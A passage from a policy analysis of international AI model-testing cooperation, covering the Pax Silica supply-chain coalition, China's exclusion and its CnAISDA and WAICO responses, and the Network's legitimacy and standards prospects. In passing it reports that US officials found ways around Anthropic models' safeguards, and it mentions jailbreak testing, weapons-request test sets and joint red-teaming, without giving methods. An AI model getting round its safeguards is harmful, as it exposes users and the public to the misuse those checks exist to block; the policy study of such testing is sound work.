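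The signers promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capacity that could give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. A file containing a trained AI model would seem to count as a sensitive technology, and the port that handles a shipment of chips is critical infrastructure.

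They also proposed five working groups. Four would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, and secure hubs for trade. The fifth would cover "SI security and resilience", SI being the American government's new term for AI. The testing institutes are most likely to enter the coalition through this fifth group. It will mainly need computer security experts if it discusses how to stop thieves from copying a model, but someone will have to test models if it has to decide which are dangerous enough to count as sensitive technology.

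So far the signers have agreed on principles and ways of working. They have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). It is also unclear how Washington will finance a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, a question raised in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

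A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied the next day that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, 凤凰网 reports. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signers of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

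Calling the coalition "blockading" is premature while its signers have no shared export controls. "Exclusive" is fairer, since nobody has invited China, but the coalition more than tripled in size in six months and admitted Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance.

Pax Silica fits the definition of security alignment, because its members are coordinating how they protect technology with China in mind. It is not yet a bloc, because its membership is still growing and it has few shared rules toward outsiders. The nearest thing to such a rule is Pax Pass, a scheme Helberg announced in June that would give pre-approved cargo from member countries faster processing through Panama. A Chinese exporter of the same goods would have to wait longer, which is a milder disadvantage than a joint refusal to sell chips.

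### Counting the overlap

| Group | Network members inside | Network members outside | Inside, but not in the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Pax Silica signers, December 2025 | 6: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Canada, EU, France, Kenya | Israel |
| Pax Silica, June 2026 | 7: Australia, EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Canada, France, Kenya | At least 14, including Germany, India and the Philippines |
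| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 6: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Canada, EU, France, Kenya | India, Israel, Qatar, UAE |
| The US and its treaty allies before 2024 | 7: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, UK, US | EU, Kenya, Singapore | Most of NATO, the Philippines and others |

The EU is hard to count. Germany, Greece, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands have each joined Pax Silica but are represented in the Network only through the EU's seat. France has its own seat in the Network but has not joined Pax Silica in its own name, although the Commission signed for the whole Union. The San Francisco count may also change. The *Financial Times* expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days, but Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signers on 3 December.

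Five of Washington's nine San Francisco partners are in the Network. If Washington had picked the nine at random from the world's countries, we would expect fewer than one to be in it. But rich countries with advanced industries and good relations with the United States are likely to be in both groups, whether or not one group led to the other.

Defence ties account for the partners better than network membership does. Only five of the nine belong to the network, but all nine had defence ties with the United States before 2024. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea were treaty allies, and Israel and Qatar were "major non-NATO allies". India had been a "major defense partner" since 2016, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates gave American forces access to bases.

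Canada, France and most of NATO stayed out of the coalition although they have defence ties too, so those ties do not explain who stayed away. France probably stayed out for political reasons. French critics called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites, and objected that it would undermine the EU's effort to depend less on foreign technology. France stayed out even though a security secretariat oversees its testing institute.

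The order in which countries joined Pax Silica also counts against a link to the Network. The best evidence for a link is that six of the first seven signers were Network members. But if the coalition had grown out of joint testing, the other Network members would have been the natural next recruits. By June 2026, the EU was the only one of them that had joined, while more than a dozen countries without a seat of their own in the Network had signed.

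### Did the testers have anything to do with it?

The Network's three joint tests all took place before Pax Silica began, so cooperation on testing could have helped lead to it. But governments were already working together to protect supply chains before the Bletchley summit and before the testing institutes existed. In 2022 the United States started the Minerals Security Partnership with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and others, to find sources of critical minerals outside China. In early 2023 it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chip-making machines.

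The other tests of causation set out earlier give clearer results. The agreements would be just as useful if nobody tested AI models, since ports would still need guarding. The diplomat who pushed for them was responsible for economic policy. India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in San Francisco without having taken part in the Network's joint tests, while Kenya, which wrote tasks for one of those tests, did not sign. Singapore led much of the testing and was a founder of Pax Silica, but its port and chip factories would have made it an obvious partner anyway.

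A second agreement from the June meeting gives the same impression. Thirty-five countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, which appears to be the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signers want rules that favour innovation and plan to look for ways to export their AI technology together. They do not mention joint testing. A coalition that had grown out of the institutes' work would probably have given the institutes a task by now.

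Testing may still have had an indirect effect, since CAISI's findings on Chinese models could have strengthened the case for Pax Silica inside the American government. But that would be one government using its own tests to support its own policy. It would be spillover from the Network only if the members' joint work had contributed, and no such contribution appears in the public texts or in what the officials who promoted them have said.

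A different agreement does mention the Network. On 9 November 2026, six days before the San Francisco signing, Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and five other countries signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The United States did not sign. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, and recognised that networks such as NAAIMES can help make results comparable (the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)).

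The Paris signers were concerned with dangers from AI models (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) and did not direct the agreement at any country. If technical work on testing led to a political agreement in November 2026, it more likely did so in Paris than in San Francisco. Even in Paris, the Network supplied methods for a plan that heads of government had adopted, and the signers included Bahrain and Sierra Leone, which are not in the Network.

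### Access to the strongest models

Alliances did not determine who could use the most powerful AI in June 2026. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", as The National reports. The order made no exception for allies such as Britain and Japan, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

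Accounts differ slightly on why the US blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, writes that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said that the order did not explain the security concern in detail, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026). In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) asked whether Britain was ready to be "cut out of the latest technology".

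The order was still in force on 25 June, when Helberg welcomed the new members of Pax Silica. In the coalition's founding text, the signers seek to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA (2026), *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*), but these were more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times (2026), *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*). By 1 July the department had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

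Asked about the dangers of AI, Helberg said that the government had managed the release of advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not be attacked. This explanation has some merit, because leaving a model available in London would also have put British companies at risk if attackers could get around its safeguards. Any exception for allies would also have taken time to arrange, since a company cannot easily tell which of its customers are foreign nationals. But when access to Mythos 5 resumed on 26 June, selected American organisations came first, and allied governments had to wait at least a few more days.

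These models were already on sale. Before a release, foreign testers depend on developers' goodwill rather than a treaty, and the June order showed that Washington can override such arrangements. Read literally, the order would have covered British government testers too, unless they had an exemption. Other governments that rely on American companies for early access now have reason to ask for a written guarantee. That guarantee would be a security agreement that arose from testing.

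### Agreements between two governments

Some bilateral agreements already cover both testing and security. In October 2025 the United States signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea that cover cooperation between testing institutes, AI exports and the protection of sensitive technology. The White House negotiated both while also holding trade talks with the two countries. Negotiators with a wider agenda seem to have included the institutes' existing partnership because it was ready and easy to add, rather than because cooperation on testing had spilled over into security.

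Testing is much less prominent in the American partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which Helberg singled out for praise in 2026. The two governments announced the partnership in May 2025 as a way for the Emirates to buy advanced American chips. In return, the Emirates promised to keep the chips from countries that Washington does not trust. The country has no part in the Network, so joint testing is evidently not a condition for close cooperation on AI.

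The renewed partnership between Britain and Canada, which includes Five Eyes reporting, comes closest to linking the testers' own work with intelligence sharing. Canada has not joined Pax Silica and did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, so this link developed outside the coalition that most resembles a bloc.

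## How has China responded to being outside the Network?

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised an "internationally inclusive" research network, but China was not among the Network's founders a year later. It has since created its own counterpart to the testing institutes, begun work on a national safety benchmark and founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai. Some of China's plans are older than the Network, so not all of this is a reaction to it.

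### Was China refused?

Britain invited China to Bletchley despite fierce opposition, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the statement announcing plans for a network. China was not invited to the San Francisco meeting that November, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published the same week.

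China had not signed the Seoul statement and had no national testing institute at the time, but neither fact explains why it was outside the Network. The organisers invited Kenya, which had not signed the statement either, and neither Kenya nor Australia had an institute.

*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, reports that some individual Chinese experts joined meetings in San Francisco although their government had no seat. It lists explanations for the government's absence that observers were discussing privately. Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of creating an institute and then being excluded. DigiChina concludes that the back story "remains unclear".

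There is some evidence for each. Elmgren and Guest describe local bodies in Beijing and Shanghai competing to become the national institute. They also thought that the Chinese government might dislike following a trend set by Britain and the United States. On the American side, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, stressed in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. His message shows the mood in Washington, but not who drew up the guest list or why.

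No application from China, or letter refusing one, has come to light. Neither may ever have existed, because the Network had no procedure for deciding who was eligible. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) pointed this out just before the meeting. A government that wanted to join could only hope for an invitation. The evidence suggests that nobody invited China to be a member, but leaves open whether it would have accepted.

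Chinese accounts are inconclusive. Li and Li (2024), in *Can't leave China out of AI*, attributed China's absence after Seoul to a wish to keep its distance from rules centred on the West, but ended by insisting that China "must not be excluded" from setting global norms. The two positions are compatible, since a government can dislike a group's terms and still object when the group writes rules for everyone.

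### An institute without a laboratory

China presented its counterpart to the testing institutes on 11 February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links eight existing bodies:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, both backed by the government
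- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of the association and draws on dozens of interviews. The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's public champion, although its website does not list her.

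CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, and its website was only in English. It does not test models. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, and it used Tsinghua's telephone number and address. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues think the loose structure suited the Chinese government, which did not have to choose among competing institutions or impose new requirements on Chinese developers. Fu said the government supported the association, but it is unclear which ministry did so.

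At the launch, CnAISDA proposed that the United Nations be the central platform for AI governance and that testing institutes around the world share good practice. It also called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The association's name suits its audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese official can use one word for both the danger of a runaway model and a threat from a foreign state.

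The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026, seventeen months after CnAISDA was launched, so the lack of an institute does not seem to explain why China remained outside. CnAISDA's lack of a laboratory is not a convincing reason either, since Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organisations, and there is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in the joint tests. However, there is no public evidence that CnAISDA asked to join.

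### What Chinese evaluators test

Several of the association's members do evaluate models. CAICT has a testing platform called Fangsheng. The Shanghai laboratory developed OpenCompass, which is widely used by evaluators, and SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Some Chinese evaluations therefore resemble those of the Network's members, while others check for answers that the government considers harmful to China's image. Singer and colleagues found the quality of the work hard to judge.

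In July 2026 a research centre led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a national safety benchmark. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the plan lists 31 risks and combines automated attacks on a model with human review. The centre wants the benchmark to help companies comply with rules, which gives the benchmark a more official role than the Network's guidance.

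Much of this would be familiar in Singapore or London, because the Network's joint tests covered privacy and jailbreaking. Tests of "content safety" would be harder to share, because China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to assess their models mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. A Chinese evaluator might therefore fail a model for answering accurately about the Tiananmen Square protests, even though an American evaluator might fail a model that refused to do so.

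Chinese security officials, like their American counterparts, have taken an interest in AI risks. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control them, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, so Chen's call does not mean that Chinese leaders share Yao's fears.

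### A rival organisation in Shanghai

China's main diplomatic project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cuba. Asia Times (2026) reports AI partnerships with 28 nations, apparently counting the signatories other than China.

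The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but WAICO is independent of the UN system. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. These places are of more practical use to a country with few AI researchers than guidance on how to set a model's token limit.

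By August WAICO had 38 members. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. A China Daily editorial accused Washington of coercing other nations into taking sides.

The details of these events only partly fit the idea that two blocs are forming. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, before it became a founding member of WAICO. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is also barely an organisation yet. China became the first of the 38 to approve the agreement in November 2026, according to EconoTimes'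 *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO's published aims do not include joint tests, so it competes with the Network mainly for influence.

China would probably have sought an organisation of its own, as it did with WAICO, even if it had a seat in the Network, though a seat might have made the project seem less urgent. Li made his proposal eight months after the San Francisco meeting, so exclusion could have prompted it. But China had already announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and had long preferred to discuss such matters at the UN. Schmitter expected outsiders to organise when a group's common rules affected them, but the Network has no rules that bind outsiders.

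### What Beijing objects to

In November 2026 Chinese officials and newspapers criticised the San Francisco Declaration. The foreign ministry's reply was fairly restrained. When a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the next meeting between Xi and President Trump, spokesperson Mao Ning repeated China's objection to closed and exclusive circles and said the two sides were in contact about the meeting (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026).

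Newspaper commentary was sharper. Science and Technology Daily predicted that leaving China out would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signers' own companies of markets. *正听* (张, 2026), a longer Chinese-language commentary from the same newspaper, argued that taking part in AI governance should not be a privilege granted by a few countries, and said that China would not leave control of key technologies in other countries' hands.

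These complaints concern a coalition that protects chips, minerals and ports, and do not mention the Network or its test methods. Li and Li's 2024 article is closer to a direct complaint about the Network. Beijing evidently minds exclusion from the supply chain more than exclusion from the Network.

### Scientists who stayed in contact

Chinese scientists worked with foreign colleagues before and after the Network's launch. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, advised on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Britain commissioned after Bletchley. Yao and Xue signed statements with Western scientists on the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, launched AIR Net (2025), an international research network on AI development and governance.

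The Singapore Consensus is the best-known result of these contacts. In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference for researchers from several countries, including China and the United States. Its organisers included Xue, the Chinese computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian who led the international report. The participants listed research priorities in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them once they are in use. A second edition followed in 2026. Chinese and American researchers could agree on the document when their governments agreed on very little because it commits no government to anything. For the same reason, it created no shared laboratory, data or tests.

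Some contacts have involved the testing institutes themselves. In October 2024, the British institute attended a meeting at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng leads. Singapore, a leading Network member, has worked with BAAI, a Chinese organisation, on red-teaming outside the Network. The United States has put BAAI on an export blacklist, which could make further contact harder.

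### Ways of letting China in

Most published proposals fall between full membership and exclusion. Adan and colleagues suggested three tiers. Core members would vote and have access to everything the group shares. Associate members would join working groups and see selected material, but not vote. Observers, such as a university centre or an individual scientist, would contribute to particular projects. China could be an associate member, or the Network could admit some Chinese researchers and institutes as observers.

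| Option | What China would get | Who supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | An equal say over methods and access to shared material | Li and Li come closest | Members may not trust China with future material |
| Associate status | Working groups and selected material, but no vote | Adan and colleagues, as a possibility | Beijing may dislike a lower rank than Kenya's |
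| Observers | Seats for chosen scientists or institutes | Adan and colleagues, as a possibility | They remain under Chinese state supervision |
| Selected topics | A role in short projects with a fixed end | Adan and colleagues; Elmgren and Guest favour direct contact with Chinese bodies | Someone has to agree on which topics are safe |
| Continued exclusion | Only what the Network publishes | Sceptics of technical cooperation in Washington | China has no stake in the Network's methods |

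Sceptics, including American policymakers, worry most that technical cooperation could help China improve technology with military uses. This concern applies mostly to future work. The Network publishes its guidance, and the AI Security Institute links to it from its website, so Chinese engineers can already read it. In Grieco's terms, a seat would add little to China's gain as long as the Network shares nothing secret with its members.

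Espionage is a different problem, because observers can learn from conversations as well as documents. One CnAISDA member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also does testing for the military industry. Accepting observers only from universities would not remove the risk, since the Chinese state supervises universities too and their presidents are generally party officials. Adan and colleagues would limit observers to particular working groups, which would protect sensitive files better than it would stop people from revealing information in conversation. The spy scandal that ended the nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s shows that suspicion about some projects can also harm fairly harmless ones.

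Another objection, which has less to do with secrecy, is that China as a full member could press for "content safety" tests that reward a model for avoiding subjects that China censors. But the Network's guidance covers how to design, run and report a test, and a rule such as keeping the final questions unseen works whatever the questions are about. The danger would be greater in joint tests, where members have to agree on which answers are acceptable. Giving China associate status would help, because the core members could choose the subjects and leave out political speech.

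The usual argument for including China is that exclusion encourages it to build a rival system. The history of computer security partly supports this, since China used the text of the Common Criteria while staying outside the arrangement, and it could use the Network's guidance in the same way. Opponents of inclusion can reply that China might build a rival system even as a member. WAICO's longer history suggests they are right about diplomacy. It is less clear whether they are right about testing, because China announced its national benchmark only in July 2026 and Chinese evaluators have not yet chosen all their methods.

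Work on selected topics seems the most sensible of these options for now. It could begin with agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, which would reveal very little, and either side could let the project lapse without a public expulsion. But it would not test whether China would share findings about its own models, which matters more for safety.

### If the Network became more concerned with security

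China publicly argues that AI belongs to all humanity and that no small group should control it, but its interests are more mixed. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, while the experts who built the association were genuinely worried about catastrophe. Beijing also wants rapid growth, and rules that slow Chinese developers would hinder it.

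China's proposals are also in tension with each other. CnAISDA wants the world to stay informed about the most advanced AI systems, which would require some scrutiny of Chinese ones. But in a paper for a UN meeting in July 2026, China wrote that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own path in developing AI. A government could use that principle to refuse foreign testers.

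The American and Japanese institutes have so far published their findings on Chinese models separately. If the Network's members began to pool restricted findings on those models, Beijing would lose no access, because it has none, but it would find a warning from ten governments harder to dismiss than one from Washington. The warning could also drive away Chinese developers' customers in countries that belong to neither camp. China could not easily prevent the tests, since its companies let anyone download many of their best models. It could tell the companies to stop offering those downloads, but they are one of the main reasons foreigners use Chinese AI.

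The unofficial contacts would probably suffer sooner. If Singapore's institute were exchanging classified assessments of Chinese models, BAAI would have good reason to wonder what happened to the results of their joint red-teaming, and American officials would ask why the joint work was continuing. Chinese scientists who favour cooperation would also find it harder to persuade their security ministry that a foreign testing institute did nothing but testing.

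Beijing and Washington could still discuss an incident channel directly, without involving the Network. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote before the talks planned for September 2026 that China truly cared about access to technology and looser export controls. A seat in the Network would provide neither, so Beijing has little reason to make concessions to get one. That would change if governments began to use the Network's methods to decide which models their companies and ministries may buy. Chinese developers would then need to pass tests that their own government had not helped design.

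## Does limited membership weaken the Network's legitimacy?

Countries besides China might one day face tests they had no part in designing. Counting every EU country, the Network's ten seats represent 35 of the 193 UN members and about one in seven people worldwide. Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East have no seat.

How much limited membership matters depends on why outsiders would accept the Network's methods. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, where people accept a decision because they or their representatives helped make it, from output legitimacy, where they accept it because it solves their problem. An unelected central bank relies mostly on output legitimacy, which it earns by keeping prices stable. A parliament still has input legitimacy when it passes a bad tax law.

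### Who takes part

The Network's input legitimacy is weak. American officials announced the members, and other governments had no way to apply. The US Department of Commerce called the ten "initial members" in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". Two years later, no new members have joined. Scientists from other governments attended the San Francisco meeting only as guests. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) argued that civil society and universities needed a role alongside the institutes' technical experts.

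*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that if the AI summits relied heavily on the Network, China and other non-members might feel excluded and take less interest in the summits too.

Another complaint is about what the members choose to study. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the institutes watch the most advanced models for biological and cyber risks, while nobody checks the AI systems that people in the Global South already live with. The paper miscounts the members as eleven and wrongly credits the Network with the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned. The joint tests also covered Swahili and Telugu. But the complaint is partly right, because the Network's guidance deals with models, and a loan-approval system in Lima may fail for reasons that no test of the underlying model would reveal.

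### What outsiders get

The Network does better on output, because it publishes its guidance and wrote it for evaluators in both member and non-member countries. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the British institute with sharing its testing software, Inspect, which gives other countries the ability to test but no authority. However, the paper calls the institute's own legitimacy strained, because ministers created it without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months.

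The quality of an institute's work seems to matter to companies. According to *The AI Safety Institute Network*, published by ICFG (now CFG), some AI developers said they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This is only an anecdote, but it is a clear example of output legitimacy.

Governments need better methods for evaluating AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no leading AI developer. It found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, only six of them in binding law. Ninety mentioned self-assessment. Most named a kind of test but gave no benchmark or definition of failure.

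The Network's guidance could help these governments choose a benchmark but not set a passing score. No government outside the Network is publicly known to have written the guidance into its own rules, though governments have had only five months to do so.

### The case for starting small

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, makes the best-known argument for limited membership. States differ in how much cooperation they want. If everyone joins at the beginning, the least willing states weaken the terms. If the most willing states begin alone and admit others gradually, as they come closer to accepting the terms, the group can end up both large and ambitious.

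A made-up example shows the trade-off between the number of members and the depth of cooperation. Ten countries rate depth on a scale from 1, publishing general advice, to 10, sharing results on unreleased models. Four would accept a depth of 8, three would stop at 5, and three would stop at 2. Every member must agree, so the least willing one sets the depth. Multiplying the number of members by the depth gives a crude measure of total cooperation.

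| Group | Members | Depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four keenest | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| The keen and the moderate | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Everyone at once | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Four, then seven | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Four, then seven, then ten | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The last two rows assume that the founders' free software and training make testing cheaper, so that the moderate countries come to accept 7 and the reluctant ones 5. Without that change, admitting all ten would bring the total back down to 20. The measure also treats all countries alike, although adding one that builds powerful models would do more for safety than adding several that do not.

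The Network has not followed this plan very closely. Its members were not simply the keenest or most capable countries, since Kenya and Australia had no institute when they joined. More importantly, the members mostly publish advice that almost any government could accept, so they have kept the group small without gaining much depth of cooperation. In the example, four countries working at a depth of 2 would score 8, which is worse than any row in the table.

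Supporters of a small group can reply that close cooperation takes time to develop. CSIS worried in 2024 that new members without expertise would slow the work, and suggested that applicants first show they could contribute. The Atlantic Council accepted that a small group decides faster but still favoured expansion. As a compromise, Adan and colleagues suggested that institutes with existing intelligence ties could share methods for national security tests, while the whole Network worked on the rest. That would allow more members without requiring all of them to handle secrets.

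### What founders decide for latecomers

Gradual enlargement disadvantages those who join late. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a powerful group can leave outsiders worse off merely by going ahead without them. They may then join because staying out would be even worse, although they would have preferred that the group had never formed.

The founders of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have already made choices that later members would inherit. NIST reported that the members' consensus of February 2026 reflected much of its own institute's work. Some choices also favour rich countries. The Network has left open whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice. If the members decide that they do not, an evaluator in Nairobi with a small budget could follow all the other advice and still fall short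 of good practice.

For now, such an evaluator can ignore the guidance. The objection becomes serious if the Network's methods turn into standards that companies must meet to sell their models.

### Three routes to a general standard

The most inclusive route is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, consists of national standards bodies with one vote each, including those of China and India. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 32 countries voted, it would take nine votes to block a standard, so China could not do so alone.

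The Network is not a standards body. Its members could ask their national standards bodies to propose its guidance to SC 42, but they have not announced any such proposal. After the Seoul meeting in July 2026, the AI Security Institute mentioned only continued coordination with standards bodies.

Chinese evaluators are also active in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that writes technical standards. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAICT, one of the organisations behind China's counterpart to the testing institutes, used the ITU's July summit to invite organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools. The Network could therefore face a competing proposal before it has made its own.

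World Trade Organization (WTO) members that regulate a product must generally base their rules on any relevant international standards. This makes the rules easier to defend if another government challenges them as a trade barrier. In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for developing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

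The Network admits members by invitation, so its guidance would probably fail the WTO's test that a standard come from an open international body. The WTO's Appellate Body applied that test in 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico relied on a standard from an international dolphin conservation agreement that new countries could join only by invitation. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the judges were not persuaded and ruled that the agreement was not open. The Network's guidance would have a much better chance of passing if SC 42 adopted the same text.

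EU law offers the quickest route to binding force. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, and a code of practice published in 2025 explains how. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites the code's requirement that others be able to reproduce a test, so European rules have influenced the Network's advice to some extent. Evidence that the Network has influenced European rules is harder to find, though CSIS expected in 2024 that the EU's AI Office might draw on the Network when it prepared the code.

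The code binds only the companies that sign it, as Schwab and colleagues explain. Developers get a legal presumption of compliance only if they follow a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. If the Network's methods became part of such a standard, they would affect every developer selling in Europe, but Kenya and India would have no vote on the standard.

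| Route | Who decides | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, including China's | No announced proposal from the Network |
| WTO recognition | Judges, if a trade dispute arises | No known ruling on AI tests; invitation-only membership is an obstacle |
| EU rules | European institutions and standards bodies | A code for signatories, but no harmonised standard for general-purpose models |

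### Everyone in the room

The United Nations has the opposite problem, with strong input legitimacy but uncertain output legitimacy. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven subjects, from AI science to child safety. The panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel also found a lack of robust ways to evaluate AI agents, the subject the Network plans to cover next.

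The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That task fell to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The results were very general. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs list four areas of agreement: AI's promise and risks, unequal access to it, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for governments to cooperate.

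Costa Rica made a more practical proposal, for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on terms, risk categories, incident reports and ways of testing models in several languages. Much of this overlaps with the Network's work, so the Network and the Dialogue could cooperate, with the Network supplying methods and the Dialogue a wider audience. But the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

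At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026)). Yet that same month NIST promised to keep pursuing American interests through the Network. The best practical argument for a small technical group is probably that it keeps the United States, which has the leading developers, involved. *Safer together* considers having the UN or the OECD host a secretariat for the Network, which would add credibility but could slow the work and draw attention away from the most advanced models. It might now also lead the United States to leave the Network.

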